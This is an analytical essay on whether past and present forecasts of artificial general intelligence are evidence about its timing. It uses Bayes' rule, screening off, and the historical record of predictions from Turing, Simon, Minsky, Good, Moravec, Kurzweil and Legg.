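An idea with unobjectionable origins could still be too vague to use. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* collects some of the competing definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft instead defined it as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. A narrow but popular product could pass the profit test, and a system able to do any job could fail it if its owner gave it away.

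The article adds that such definitions mainly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build AGI. That may explain why a company chose a definition, but anyone can judge the definition's clarity without knowing the company's motives. In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) make the objection on its merits, arguing that talk of AGI has mired the field in controversy rather than helping it converge on shared goals.

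If the concept of AGI really is too vague, the question of how near it is has no answer, and saying it is far away is as empty as saying it is close. In September 2026, Monroe complained in *The AGI Inquisition* (2026) that the heads of Nvidia and OpenAI were saying the release of the model GPT-6 Astra had brought the age of AGI. A sceptic who answers them by calling the term meaningless can't also claim that AGI is decades off. To make that claim, she has to choose a definition. She can then ask what existing systems still fail to do, though people disagree about how to measure this.

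Heaven also has an objection that doesn't depend on history. He argues that intelligence is not a quantity one can keep increasing by adding data or computing power, since brilliant people are often hopeless outside their own field. This would be a serious problem for a theory that a single ingredient produces every ability. But if AGI means doing nearly all the cognitive work people can do, a machine could get there by acquiring many separate abilities, even if it were better at some than others.

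Heaven complains that when predicted deadlines pass, believers set new ones. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 and it disappointed them, he writes, they pushed their dates back instead of concluding that AGI was unattainable, or at least unattainable with language models. He also quotes Goertzel, who doubts that language models can become AGI but admits that "you can't prove it's not true". Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking in technology circles, told Heaven about a group in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. When some of them died, the others decided each death was a kind of suicide.

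This objection is to how believers treat evidence, so it would count against a belief of any origin. It applies fully to the claim that AGI will come some day, since that claim can't be refuted by any date passing without AGI. But the claim is compatible with AGI arriving next year or in 500 years, so showing that it is untestable doesn't help us judge which is more likely.

Moving a predicted date back can also be the right response to bad news. A forecaster might give AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each of the next five years and a 50 per cent chance of arriving later or never. If two years pass without AGI and she learns nothing else, she should raise each of the remaining three years to 12.5 per cent and "later or never" to 62.5 per cent. The date by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived moves back, and her confidence that it will arrive within the original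 five years falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent. The immortalists' confidence, by contrast, never fell. Forecasters need to write down their probabilities before the results come in so that the two cases can be told apart.

### Who profits from the forecast

SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) reports that a major part of SpaceX's pitch to investors depended on the claim that the technology industry was on the verge of AGI or something beyond it. A senior executive at another AI company told *MIT Technology Review* that AGI always has to be six months to a year away. If it were further off, the executive said, the company could not recruit from the trading firm Jane Street, and if it were nearly here, there would be no point.

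This genetic argument does bear on the evidence, because much of what the public hears about AGI is testimony. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (2025) describes how the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein told his audience that "person after person" from AI laboratories and government was saying that AGI was about to happen. Most readers cannot inspect an unreleased model, so they have to decide how far to trust such people.

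How much a claim that AGI is near should move a listener depends on whether the speaker would have made it anyway. Suppose that a chief executive who is raising money would call AGI near 95 per cent of the time if it were near, and 80 per cent of the time if it were not. A listener who began at even odds should move only to about 54 per cent. An engineer with nothing to sell, who would make the claim 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent if it were false, should move the same listener to 80 per cent. If the executive did not call AGI near, the listener should drop to 20 per cent, because the executive would hold back only 5 per cent of the time if AGI were near, but 20 per cent if it were not. At worst, the executive would call AGI near equally often in both cases, and the claim should not move the listener at all.

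Some critics extend the argument to people who warn about AI. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* suggests that both the hype and the warnings help AI companies by inspiring the awe that attracts funding, and that even a slowdown might give some of them more time to profit before selling shares. It grants that there are many true believers. But if optimism, alarm and calls for delay all count as marketing, then nothing a company's employees say could be evidence against the theory. Heaven finds the same fault in predictions of AGI.

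Statements are harder to explain away when the speaker gives something up to make them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, before warning in 2026 that AI companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. His resignation suggests that he was sincere, but sincere people can still be wrong about when such a system will arrive.

The AI Now Institute also cites a March 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, who have less of a commercial stake in AGI. Of those surveyed, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is much better evidence about how close the field is to AGI than anything about mythology. But it has limits, since the question was about one method rather than when AGI would arrive, academics can have careers invested in rival methods, and AI has advanced a great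 deal since the survey.

### The argument from eminent founders

Supporters of AGI can also argue from the idea's origins, saying that it must be coming because such able people foresaw it. In a 1951 radio broadcast, Turing said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, described an "intelligence explosion" in which a machine cleverer than any person designs still cleverer ones. John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence with colleagues in a 1955 funding proposal, wanted to make machines that used language and improved themselves.

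Heaven quotes the same broadcast and the same proposal to show where the myth began. Readers who already expect AGI will find Turing far-sighted, and those who don't will see him as an early source of hype, so the quotation mostly leaves readers with the opinion they already had.

Turing's remark is also conditional. He was describing the interval between the first thinking machines and machines that surpass us, and did not say when it would begin. He could have been entirely right in 1951 whether the first thinking machine was ten years away or two hundred. Good's explosion likewise starts only after someone builds the first machine that surpasses us, although he also gave dates, which we can check like any other forecast. The passage from McCarthy's proposal only sets out a goal.

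Even if the founders were brilliant and sincere, their authority supports at most the claim that AGI is possible. Turing had shown in 1936 that a single machine could carry out any computation that can be written as a list of exact steps. If thinking is a computation of that kind, which is disputed, a computer could in principle think. This argument should interest anyone who considers AGI impossible, but they can examine it themselves, and Turing's fame adds little once they have. He also could not have known in 1951 which abilities would be hard to build, since electronic computers were only a few years old.

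The list of founders is selective as well. Andrew Ng, who founded the research group Google Brain, told Heaven that he had thought the idea of AGI loony, and most serious researchers of the 2000s considered it a bit of a joke. One could cite these equally distinguished researchers to argue that AGI was not coming. Good and Turing were also colleagues, so their views may not have been independent. We could tell whether eminent researchers are good guides to the future of AI only by checking how often all the leading researchers of a period were right.

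This kind of deference continues today. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball objects to the assumption that the people who make AI must know best. One of his examples is Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a greater than 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was "not unreasonable", and the presenter could only answer "Wow". Hinton does have one advantage over Turing in judging how near AGI is, because he has seen modern AI systems at work. His opinion of what they can do deserves weight for that reason, and so would the opinion of an unknown researcher who had studied them as closely.

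## When an old forecast is evidence about the present

A forecast is evidence about the future only if how likely people are to make it depends on whether it is true. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how much such evidence should change one's mind. Probability theory also explains why a forecast usually stops mattering once someone can measure what it was about, and why a few old forecasts still provide some evidence.

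### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so odds of 1 to 4 mean a 20 per cent chance. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after seeing evidence by multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a patient from a population with one sick person for every four healthy ones. A test comes back positive for 90 per cent of sick people and 30 per cent of healthy ones, so the likelihood ratio is 3. A positive result turns odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 3 to 4, or about a 43 per cent chance that the patient is sick.

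Suppose someone starts with the same odds of 1 to 4 that AI will have general capability within ten years, then hears a forecaster say "soon". What she should conclude depends on the forecaster's habits.

| How often the forecaster says "soon" | Likelihood ratio | Chance after "soon" | Chance if he doesn't say it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time if the claim is true, 60% if it is false | 1 | 20% | 20% |
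| 80% if true, 60% if false | 4/3 | 25% | 11% |
| 20% if true, 80% if false | 1/4 | 6% | 50% |

People who argue "they say it will be soon, so it won't be" need a forecaster like the one in the bottom row, who is anti-reliable in Klement's sense. They must also accept the last column, where the chance of general capability within ten years rises to 50 per cent if this forecaster stops saying "soon". Few sceptics would agree to that, and most would probably treat a pessimistic expert as a further reason for doubt, but the same person's optimism and pessimism cannot both be evidence against a claim.

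A more common complaint is that AI researchers have always said "soon". If they would say it whether or not AGI was close, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 20 per cent. To lower it to 6 per cent, a sceptic would have to explain why researchers say "soon" more often when AGI is far away. Perhaps laboratories make their boldest promises when progress has stalled and they need to reassure their funders, but that explanation needs its own evidence.

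Nobody can observe these percentages directly, because AI has only one history. People have to estimate them, for example from the track records of similar forecasters.

We can multiply the likelihood ratios of several forecasters only if their forecasts are independent given the truth. Ten independent forecasters like the one in the middle row, all saying "soon", would raise the chance from 20 to about 82 per cent. If nine of them had copied the tenth, it would rise only to 25 per cent.

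### Screening off

Hans Reichenbach, who separated the context of discovery from the context of justification, also explained in *The Direction of Time* (1956) how one piece of evidence can make another redundant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates his account with a barometer. Storms often follow a fall in the barometer because a drop in air pressure causes both. Someone who already knows that the pressure has dropped learns nothing more from the barometer about whether a storm is coming.

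In Reichenbach's terminology, the pressure screens off the barometer from the storm. The two are conditionally independent, which one can write as

P(storm | pressure, barometer) = P(storm | pressure).

The vertical bar means "given". Without the pressure reading, the barometer is still good evidence of a storm.

The same thing happens in a chain of causes. If one thing causes another only through intermediate variables, the two are statistically independent once those variables are known (Glymour, Spirtes and Scheines, *Causal inference*, 1991). Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) gives an example. A garden sprinkler runs for 10 per cent of the night, and while it is on, there is a 90 per cent chance that the pavement is slippery. If we know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9 per cent. Once we know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90 per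 cent, and learning that it is also night does not change it.

Yudkowsky applies this to experts. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments persuade experts, so an expert's opinion is a sign that good arguments exist. If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks, a listener should trust the geologist far more. But if both then make equally good technical cases, with references that check out, and the listener can follow them, the geologist keeps at most a small advantage.

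An authority keeps some advantage. Yudkowsky concedes that a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and that judging a step in an argument can take intuitions that come only from decades of experience. A listener who cannot follow the technical case still has to rely on credentials.

Old forecasts of AGI are usually at the end of a similar chain. The state of the field gave a researcher certain reasons, and the reasons led to a forecast. Someone who knows the present state of the field has better information than anything the forecast could reveal about its state in 1960. If the old forecast has no other connection with the outcome, then

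P(AGI is near | present state, old forecast) = P(AGI is near | present state).

### The morning guess and the milestone

A traveller walking to a town guesses at breakfast that he will have 20 miles left at noon. At noon he passes a milestone marked 8 miles to the town. If the milestone is accurate, his guess no longer matters, and neither does his experience as a walker or his reason for guessing 20.

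Measurements usually contain some error, so the guess still gets a little weight. If neither figure is systematically too high or too low and their errors are independent, the best way to combine them is to weight each by its precision. Precision is one divided by the square of the typical error. If the typical error is 10 miles for the guess and 1 mile for the milestone, their precisions are 1/100 and 1. The guess then gets about 1 per cent of the weight, and the combined estimate is 8.1 miles.

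If moss covers the milestone and the traveller can read the figure only to within 10 miles, the guess and the reading each get half the weight, and the estimate rises to 14 miles. But a poor reading doesn't make a bad guess useful, because a guess that could easily be 50 miles out would still get only about 4 per cent of the weight.

It also matters whether the guess and the milestone are independent. If the traveller based his guess on the same faulty survey that the road-builders used to place the milestone, agreement between the two should not reassure him much.

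An old forecast can still be useful if the forecaster knew of an obstacle that present tests do not detect. A traveller might guess at breakfast that a town is 20 miles away, and also remember that a flood destroyed the bridge outside it. If he passes a milestone at noon, he can forget his guess, but he still needs to remember the bridge because the milestone gives only the distance. Similarly, the forecaster's information about the obstacle remains useful, but anyone who has it can disregard the forecast itself.

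An old forecast can still be some evidence about the present if current measurements are poor, if the forecast relied on a mechanism that still operates, or if the expectation itself changed what happened.

### When the present is hard to measure

In December 2009 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, published his yearly review of predictions under the title *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He thought the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI was 2025. His average estimate was 2028, and he was 90 per cent confident that it would come between 2018 and 2036. He thought understanding the brain's cortex would be the hardest part. Many people were working on it, but he found it difficult to say how much real progress they were making.

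An outsider in 2009 had no milestone by which to judge progress, so Legg's opinion deserved more weight than it would have otherwise. How much more depended on the likely size of his error. Carl Shulman, commenting on the post, asked Legg whether people of similar ability and knowledge gave similar dates. If they did not, Shulman argued, Legg needed a good explanation for the disagreement to justify 90 per cent confidence in a window of 18 years. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI had roughly similar estimates, but admitted that this was quite likely due to selection bias. Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and neuroscience, as someone who disagreed strongly.

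Shulman's objection applies to any period when measurement is poor. If equally well-informed people give dates that are decades apart, at least some of them must be wrong by decades. Their forecasts may therefore be weak evidence even if they are the best available.

Present AI systems are much easier to test than the prospects of neuroscience were in 2009, but the tests cover some abilities better than others. The old forecasts matter most for abilities that nobody can yet test well, and even then only if the forecasters knew something about those abilities.

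### Forecasts from computing power

The best-known old forecasts of AGI that relied on a mechanism used the growth of computing power. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), by the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec, gave the most complete calculation. Moravec started from the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS.

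Moravec then extrapolated the price of computing. Computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, and by the late 1990s it seemed to be doubling every year. He predicted that at that pace home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

Moravec found support in chess for his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But Moravec gave no separate evidence for that fraction, so the match does little to confirm his estimate.

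The theory also explained why earlier forecasts had failed. From 1960 to 1990, computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful, but Moravec found that the computers AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS. On his account, researchers had been trying to get intelligence from machines about as powerful as an insect's brain, so three decades of slow progress did not show that it was out of reach.

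Moravec's dates changed over the years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalled that in 1974 he estimated the brain at a trillion operations per second and thought a project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings could build a computer that fast in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he was hoping for a supercomputer in about 20 years. In the mid-1980s he raised the estimate to 10 trillion and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it again to 100 trillion (100 million MIPS) and predicted a $1,000 computer by about 2030.

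Moravec's estimate of how much computation the brain does grew a hundredfold, but this alone delays the date by only about 13 years if computing power doubles every two years, and by less than seven if it doubles every year. Most of the delay came from his giving up on a giant project and waiting for cheap machines instead. The early dates depended on spending that never happened, so it would be unfair to count them as ordinary failures.

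The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a similar method to predict far greater changes in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected $1,000 to buy about 10<sup>17</sup> calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10<sup>26</sup> by the mid-2040s, and he dated the Singularity, an upheaval caused by machine intelligence, to 2045. He also predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a person. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructed the book's argument and concluded that the 2045 date appears to come largely from extrapolating hardware, combined with a guess about how much computing would transform society.

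Computing power per dollar would have to double roughly every five months to grow from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> in about 13 years. Kurzweil believed that the growth rate was increasing. Legg saw some evidence for this in 2009 but doubted it would last much longer.

Legg's forecast relied less on hardware. He predicted that the fastest supercomputers would reach about 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second (an exaflop) by 2020, but he thought computing power would probably no longer be what prevented AGI. The main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. More computing power would help them search and let them use less efficient algorithms. *Halloween nightmare scenario early 2020s* (2009), a blog post about his reasoning, describes a scenario in which many groups work on designs modelled on the brain and the most promising get access to exaflop machines,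 where an almost human-level program might suddenly become superintelligent.

### Whether the model succeeded or only the date

These forecasts look much better now than when they were made. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (Shakirov, 2016) quotes a later version of Legg's forecast, which still gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average. AI has advanced enormously since then, and Legg gave a date close to his old one in an interview reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. By minimal AGI he means an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform.

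A forecast of this kind combines a claim about how fast computing will grow, a claim about how much of it AGI needs, and an assumption that somebody will find the right programs. The claim about growth has done well. The first supercomputer to pass an exaflop on the standard test did so in 2022, two years later than Legg predicted, after decades of growth that many people had said could not continue. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, test such trends by asking whether they would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. They find it hard to imagine our technological civilisation continuing without something like Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip.

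Kurzweil's broader "law of accelerating returns", from his 2001 essay of that name, fails the same test. It covers biological evolution as well as technology, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that a meteor strike or a worse Black Death could have shifted its dates enormously. They also had nine volunteers assess his 1999 predictions for 2009, and 42 per cent of the assessments were "true" or "weakly true", which they considered impressive for such specific predictions. But one of the reviews that Kurzweil commissioned himself scored him at 127 out of 147, so Armstrong and colleagues advise paying more attention to his model than to his judgement.

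The claim about how much computing AGI needs has had a much weaker test. In 2009 Legg mentioned a 20-petaflop supercomputer due in little more than a year. That is about 200 times Moravec's figure for the brain, if we treat the two units as comparable, yet human-level AI did not follow. Moravec could explain this, since he expected nobody would waste such an expensive machine on imitating a person. But this means reaching the figure is not enough, because researchers also need access to the machines and programs that use them well.

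Moravec's teacher John McCarthy thought the main difficulty was programs. According to Moravec, McCarthy wrote that existing computers were already powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Recent progress does not clearly favour either man's view, because computing power and algorithms improved together. But it counts against McCarthy's claim that the computers of his day were powerful enough, since nobody has built anything like today's systems on them.

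Armstrong and colleagues call the two kinds of work grind and insight. People can often predict how long grind will take, and the paper's best example is Moore's law. Its example of insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was unsolved when they wrote, and they ask how anyone would predict when it would be solved. If building AGI takes that kind of insight, they argue, forecasts of its date are much less reliable, and a chart of computing power does little to improve them.

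A forecast date can also be right because errors in its inputs cancel. Moravec thought machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, but companies have since spent billions of dollars on computers for AI. If he underestimated both how much computing AGI needs and how much people would pay for it, the first mistake would make his date too early and the second would make it too late, so the date could still be about right.

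People who relied on the same growth in computing also disagreed about the date. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected robots with 100 trillion instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about two decades after the date he gave for the hardware. Shakirov, writing in 2016, extrapolated from recent neural network results and thought human-level AI reasonably likely within five to ten years. With so many different dates predicted, at least one is likely to be close, so picking it out afterwards proves little.

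More specific predictions are better evidence for the model behind them. Moravec predicted that large factory computers would train AI programs on huge amounts of data and that companies would then copy the results into many smaller machines. This is roughly how developers now produce and distribute AI models. Legg guessed that within ten years machine learning would yield generative models powerful enough to do the work of the cortex. Large generative models did become central to AI, but not the deep belief networks or liquid computation models he named. He also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI", with basic vision, movement and language, by the end of 2019. The closest early candidate, DeepMind's Gato, came out in 2022.

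Once someone can put current figures into Moravec's calculation, it hardly matters that he made it. Its age does matter, because in 1998 he could not have adjusted his model to fit what happened afterwards. A person who draws a curve through today's results can nearly always make it fit, whether or not the theory behind it is true, so a good fit has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is little evidence for the theory. A false theory from 1998 would have been less likely to fit later results, so a good fit is stronger evidence for Moravec's model than for a curve drawn today.

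### Expectations that change what happens

Forecasters can also affect the events they predict. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), by Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente, is the standard survey of research on this. It describes expectations as generative, because promises attract interest and investment and guide what researchers do. Inflated promises can also lead to disappointment, which damages a field's reputation and reduces investment.

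Moore's law is partly an expectation of this kind. Moravec wrote that the doubling of computer capacity became "an industry given", so companies tried to beat it if they wanted to grow and lost business if they fell behind. Each company had to keep up because it expected its rivals to. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the law may depend on a free market, and note that Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones. The Soviet economy had other problems, so the comparison is only suggestive.

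High expectations first attracted money to AI and later helped drive it away. Moravec recounts that in the 1950s the promise of thinking machines won the few AI centres some of the largest computers then available. By 1960 the first reasoning and translation programs had disappointed people, but the United States continued to support the work moderately because the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite had made it afraid of another surprise. Military funding fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, and AI laboratories made do with ageing equipment. In a reply to commentators, Moravec (1998) gave lack of money as a major reason AI did not have more computing power, and a minor one as the fact that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they did not need it.

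If Moravec is right, the early promises helped delay their own fulfillment. They raised hopes that 1-MIPS computers could not meet, and the disappointment kept researchers on such computers for decades. He compares this with chess, which was prestigious enough that computer companies kept lending their best machines. Chess programs improved steadily and reached the level of the world champion in 1997. The comparison is useful but not decisive, because chess may suit fast computers better than vision or language does. Funders may also have been right to withdraw if the methods of the time were bad. Moravec also had a stake in this explanation, since the lost decades would count against his theory if he could not explain them.

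Legg expected AGI in the 2020s and co-founded a company to build it, and that company produced Gato. Because he could help make his forecast come true, he is a less impartial witness than an astronomer predicting an eclipse, but the progress is still real.

Measurements of present progress already reflect most of the effect of past expectations. Suppose a traveller believed at breakfast that the town was close, so he walked fast and packed no lunch. The milestone he reaches reflects the extra ground he covered, but not his hunger, which may slow him down in the afternoon. Present tests of AI likewise reflect whatever past enthusiasm funded, but they don't show whether investors will keep funding it or how they will react if the next systems disappoint them.

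Old expectations can even become more informative after a measurement. Yudkowsky gives the example of two dice. Knowing the number on one die doesn't help you predict the other until you also know the total. If the total is 7 and the first die shows 6, the second must show 1. Similarly, AI systems might have reached their present ability because the problem was fairly easy or because investors spent a great deal on it. Given what the systems can do, learning that high expectations attracted enormous sums makes it less likely that the problem was easy and more likely that progress would slow if the money ran out.

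## The record of predictions about human-level AI

Anyone who argues that researchers have promised AGI before should be able to say who promised it and by what date. The usual evidence is a few quotations from the 1950s and 1960s, but one of the best known reads differently in context, and the supposed speaker of another denied saying it. Researchers have since collected dozens more predictions and surveyed thousands of AI scientists. The results depend heavily on whom they included and how they asked the question.

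### What the founders said

For his 2016 review, Muehlhauser traced many early predictions to their original sources. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would, among other feats, become chess champion and write music that critics would take seriously. He also said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this broader prediction. His chess forecast was wrong by 30 years, but it was not a forecast of AGI.

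In 1960, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". People who quote this usually leave out what follows, where he expected humans to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, meaning those where the machines' lead over them was smallest. His examples included operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service.

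On a plain reading, Simon expected machines to be technically capable of any job by 1980, and he was wrong. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been talking about human-level AI. But the context qualifies the forecast less than this suggests, because Simon distinguished between what machines would be able to do and what they would be economical to use for.

Marvin Minsky, another of the field's founders, said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He was 33 at the time and died in 2016, but the word "may" makes the prediction hard to score. In 1967 he published a much firmer one, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell in the 1990s, which makes this one of the clearest failures among the early predictions.

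A more extravagant prediction appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970, when the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this wishful and that a common reply was "give us 15 years". According to the historian Pamela McCorduck, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up".

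Darrach made other mistakes. He misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot in his article, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said Darrach described things he had never seen.

Minsky's denial has weaknesses too. Muehlhauser could not find the rebuttal. Minsky later recalled that in 1970 he had shared John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take "four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that view before 1981. Nobody can now establish what Minsky told Darrach, so it is safer to judge him by what he published in 1967.

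I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, changed his predicted dates several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which put it between 1972 and 1989. He was assuming that somebody would build one within 100 years, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he guessed that the explosion would come in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he thought an "ultraintelligent machine" would probably arrive before the end of the century, and by 1970 he was predicting one in "c. 1994 ± 10".

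Between 1962 and 1970, Good's central date moved 16 years later, though eight years had passed. He was unusually open about his uncertainty but still underestimated it, since the last of his ranges ended in 2004 and no such machine had been built by then.

Some of this optimism came from a belief, shared by many of the first AI researchers, that a few principles underlay all intelligent behaviour and that a program able to play great chess would reveal them. They also expected to learn fairly soon how people think. Hans Moravec wrote that when McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, building a fully intelligent machine within a decade was a plausible goal. McCarthy said in 2006 that AI had turned out harder than the early researchers had thought.

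### The cautious voices

Other scientists of the same period doubted that human-level AI was close. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had taken part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field. In 1961 he said that recognising patterns or translating languages efficiently might require a new kind of computer, which could be very difficult to invent. Two years later he wrote that the prospect of machines outsmarting people and taking over was "a long way in the future", if it ever came. He did not expect spectacular results from simulated networks of nerve cells within a decade or two. Such networks later became the basis of modern AI, but this took much longer than two decades.

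Shannon was not pessimistic about technology in general. He warned that forecasts are usually too conservative, because people extend trends linearly when science tends to grow exponentially.

John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, was a little more sceptical than Shannon. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told Pierce that his picture of computing was static and partly obsolete. Minsky said he would bet that an existing computer, the IBM 704, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. He thought it possible but unlikely that a 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" A smartphone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704.

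The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected people and computers to work as partners long before machines could work alone. In 1960 he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much thinking of military significance by themselves until 1980. He calculated that this left about 15 years to use the partnership, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

The most substantial critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote the report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation in 1965. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus's criticisms of the methods of the time were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues also found Dreyfus prescient, although they point out that the Dartmouth scientists' plans should, by any reasonable standard, have been more reliable than an outsider's opinion.

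Some critics had poor reasons for their doubts. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, ruled out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser objects that human brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, so it is unclear why machines could not be. Someone who expected slow progress because of Taube's argument would have been right by luck.

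Muehlhauser tried to work out what he would have believed. If he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject, mostly talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he thinks he might well have shared their hopes. If he had spent more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits he cannot be sure, because he already knows what happened.

It is also hard to tell how typical the optimists were. The vast majority of early AI publications contained no opinion on how soon the field would reach human-level intelligence, and a researcher who thought it was far off had little reason to publish a date. The surviving predictions may therefore make the field look more confident than it was.

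In the earliest known survey, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence said when they expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported the results the next year. According to Muehlhauser's summary, 27 per cent expected such computers within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years.

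Nearly three-quarters of these specialists did not expect human-level AI by 1992. The 42 per cent who did not expect it until after 2022 seem to have been the most accurate. But the group as a whole was too optimistic. If the answers between 20 and 50 years were evenly spread, the median respondent expected to wait a little over 40 years, until about 2014. Michie's survey also came at the end of the most hopeful period, and researchers might have given earlier dates in 1960. The respondents do not seem to have stated how confident they were.

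### After 1973

Muehlhauser dates the peak of AI hype to 1956–1973. In 1973 a report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities, and the American defence research agency DARPA cut its AI funding at about the same time. Historians disagree about how much damage this did, and the AI researcher Nils Nilsson remembered the decade from 1975 as a boom. But Muehlhauser's sources agree that by the mid-1970s most researchers had begun to realise how hard human-level AI would be. Danny Hillis, who arrived at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as a student in 1974, found its AI laboratory in "explosive growth". He recalled that a few years later the methods behind its simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems.

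Enthusiasm returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. One of them configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and saved the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser believes that the excitement was mainly about useful, narrow programs, although people often count this boom as a second broken promise of thinking machines. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened with the question of whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, then mostly described how difficult even simple programs were.

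At a 1984 panel discussion during the boom, senior researchers also reminded colleagues of the earlier failed predictions and warned them not to raise expectations too high. The term "AI winter" comes from that discussion.

One collection of published forecasts contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. Moravec made two of them and the AI scientist David Waltz made the other, and all three extrapolated the growth of computing power. The collection is incomplete, since Muehlhauser found several forecasts that it lacked. Even so, hardly any experts seem to have predicted human-level AI during those roughly 20 years, contrary to the common story that they have renewed the same promise every decade.

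### The database of 95 predictions

The most cited study of AI forecasts is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It used 257 predictions that two researchers had gathered for the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Of these, 95 were predictions of when AI with human-like abilities would arrive.

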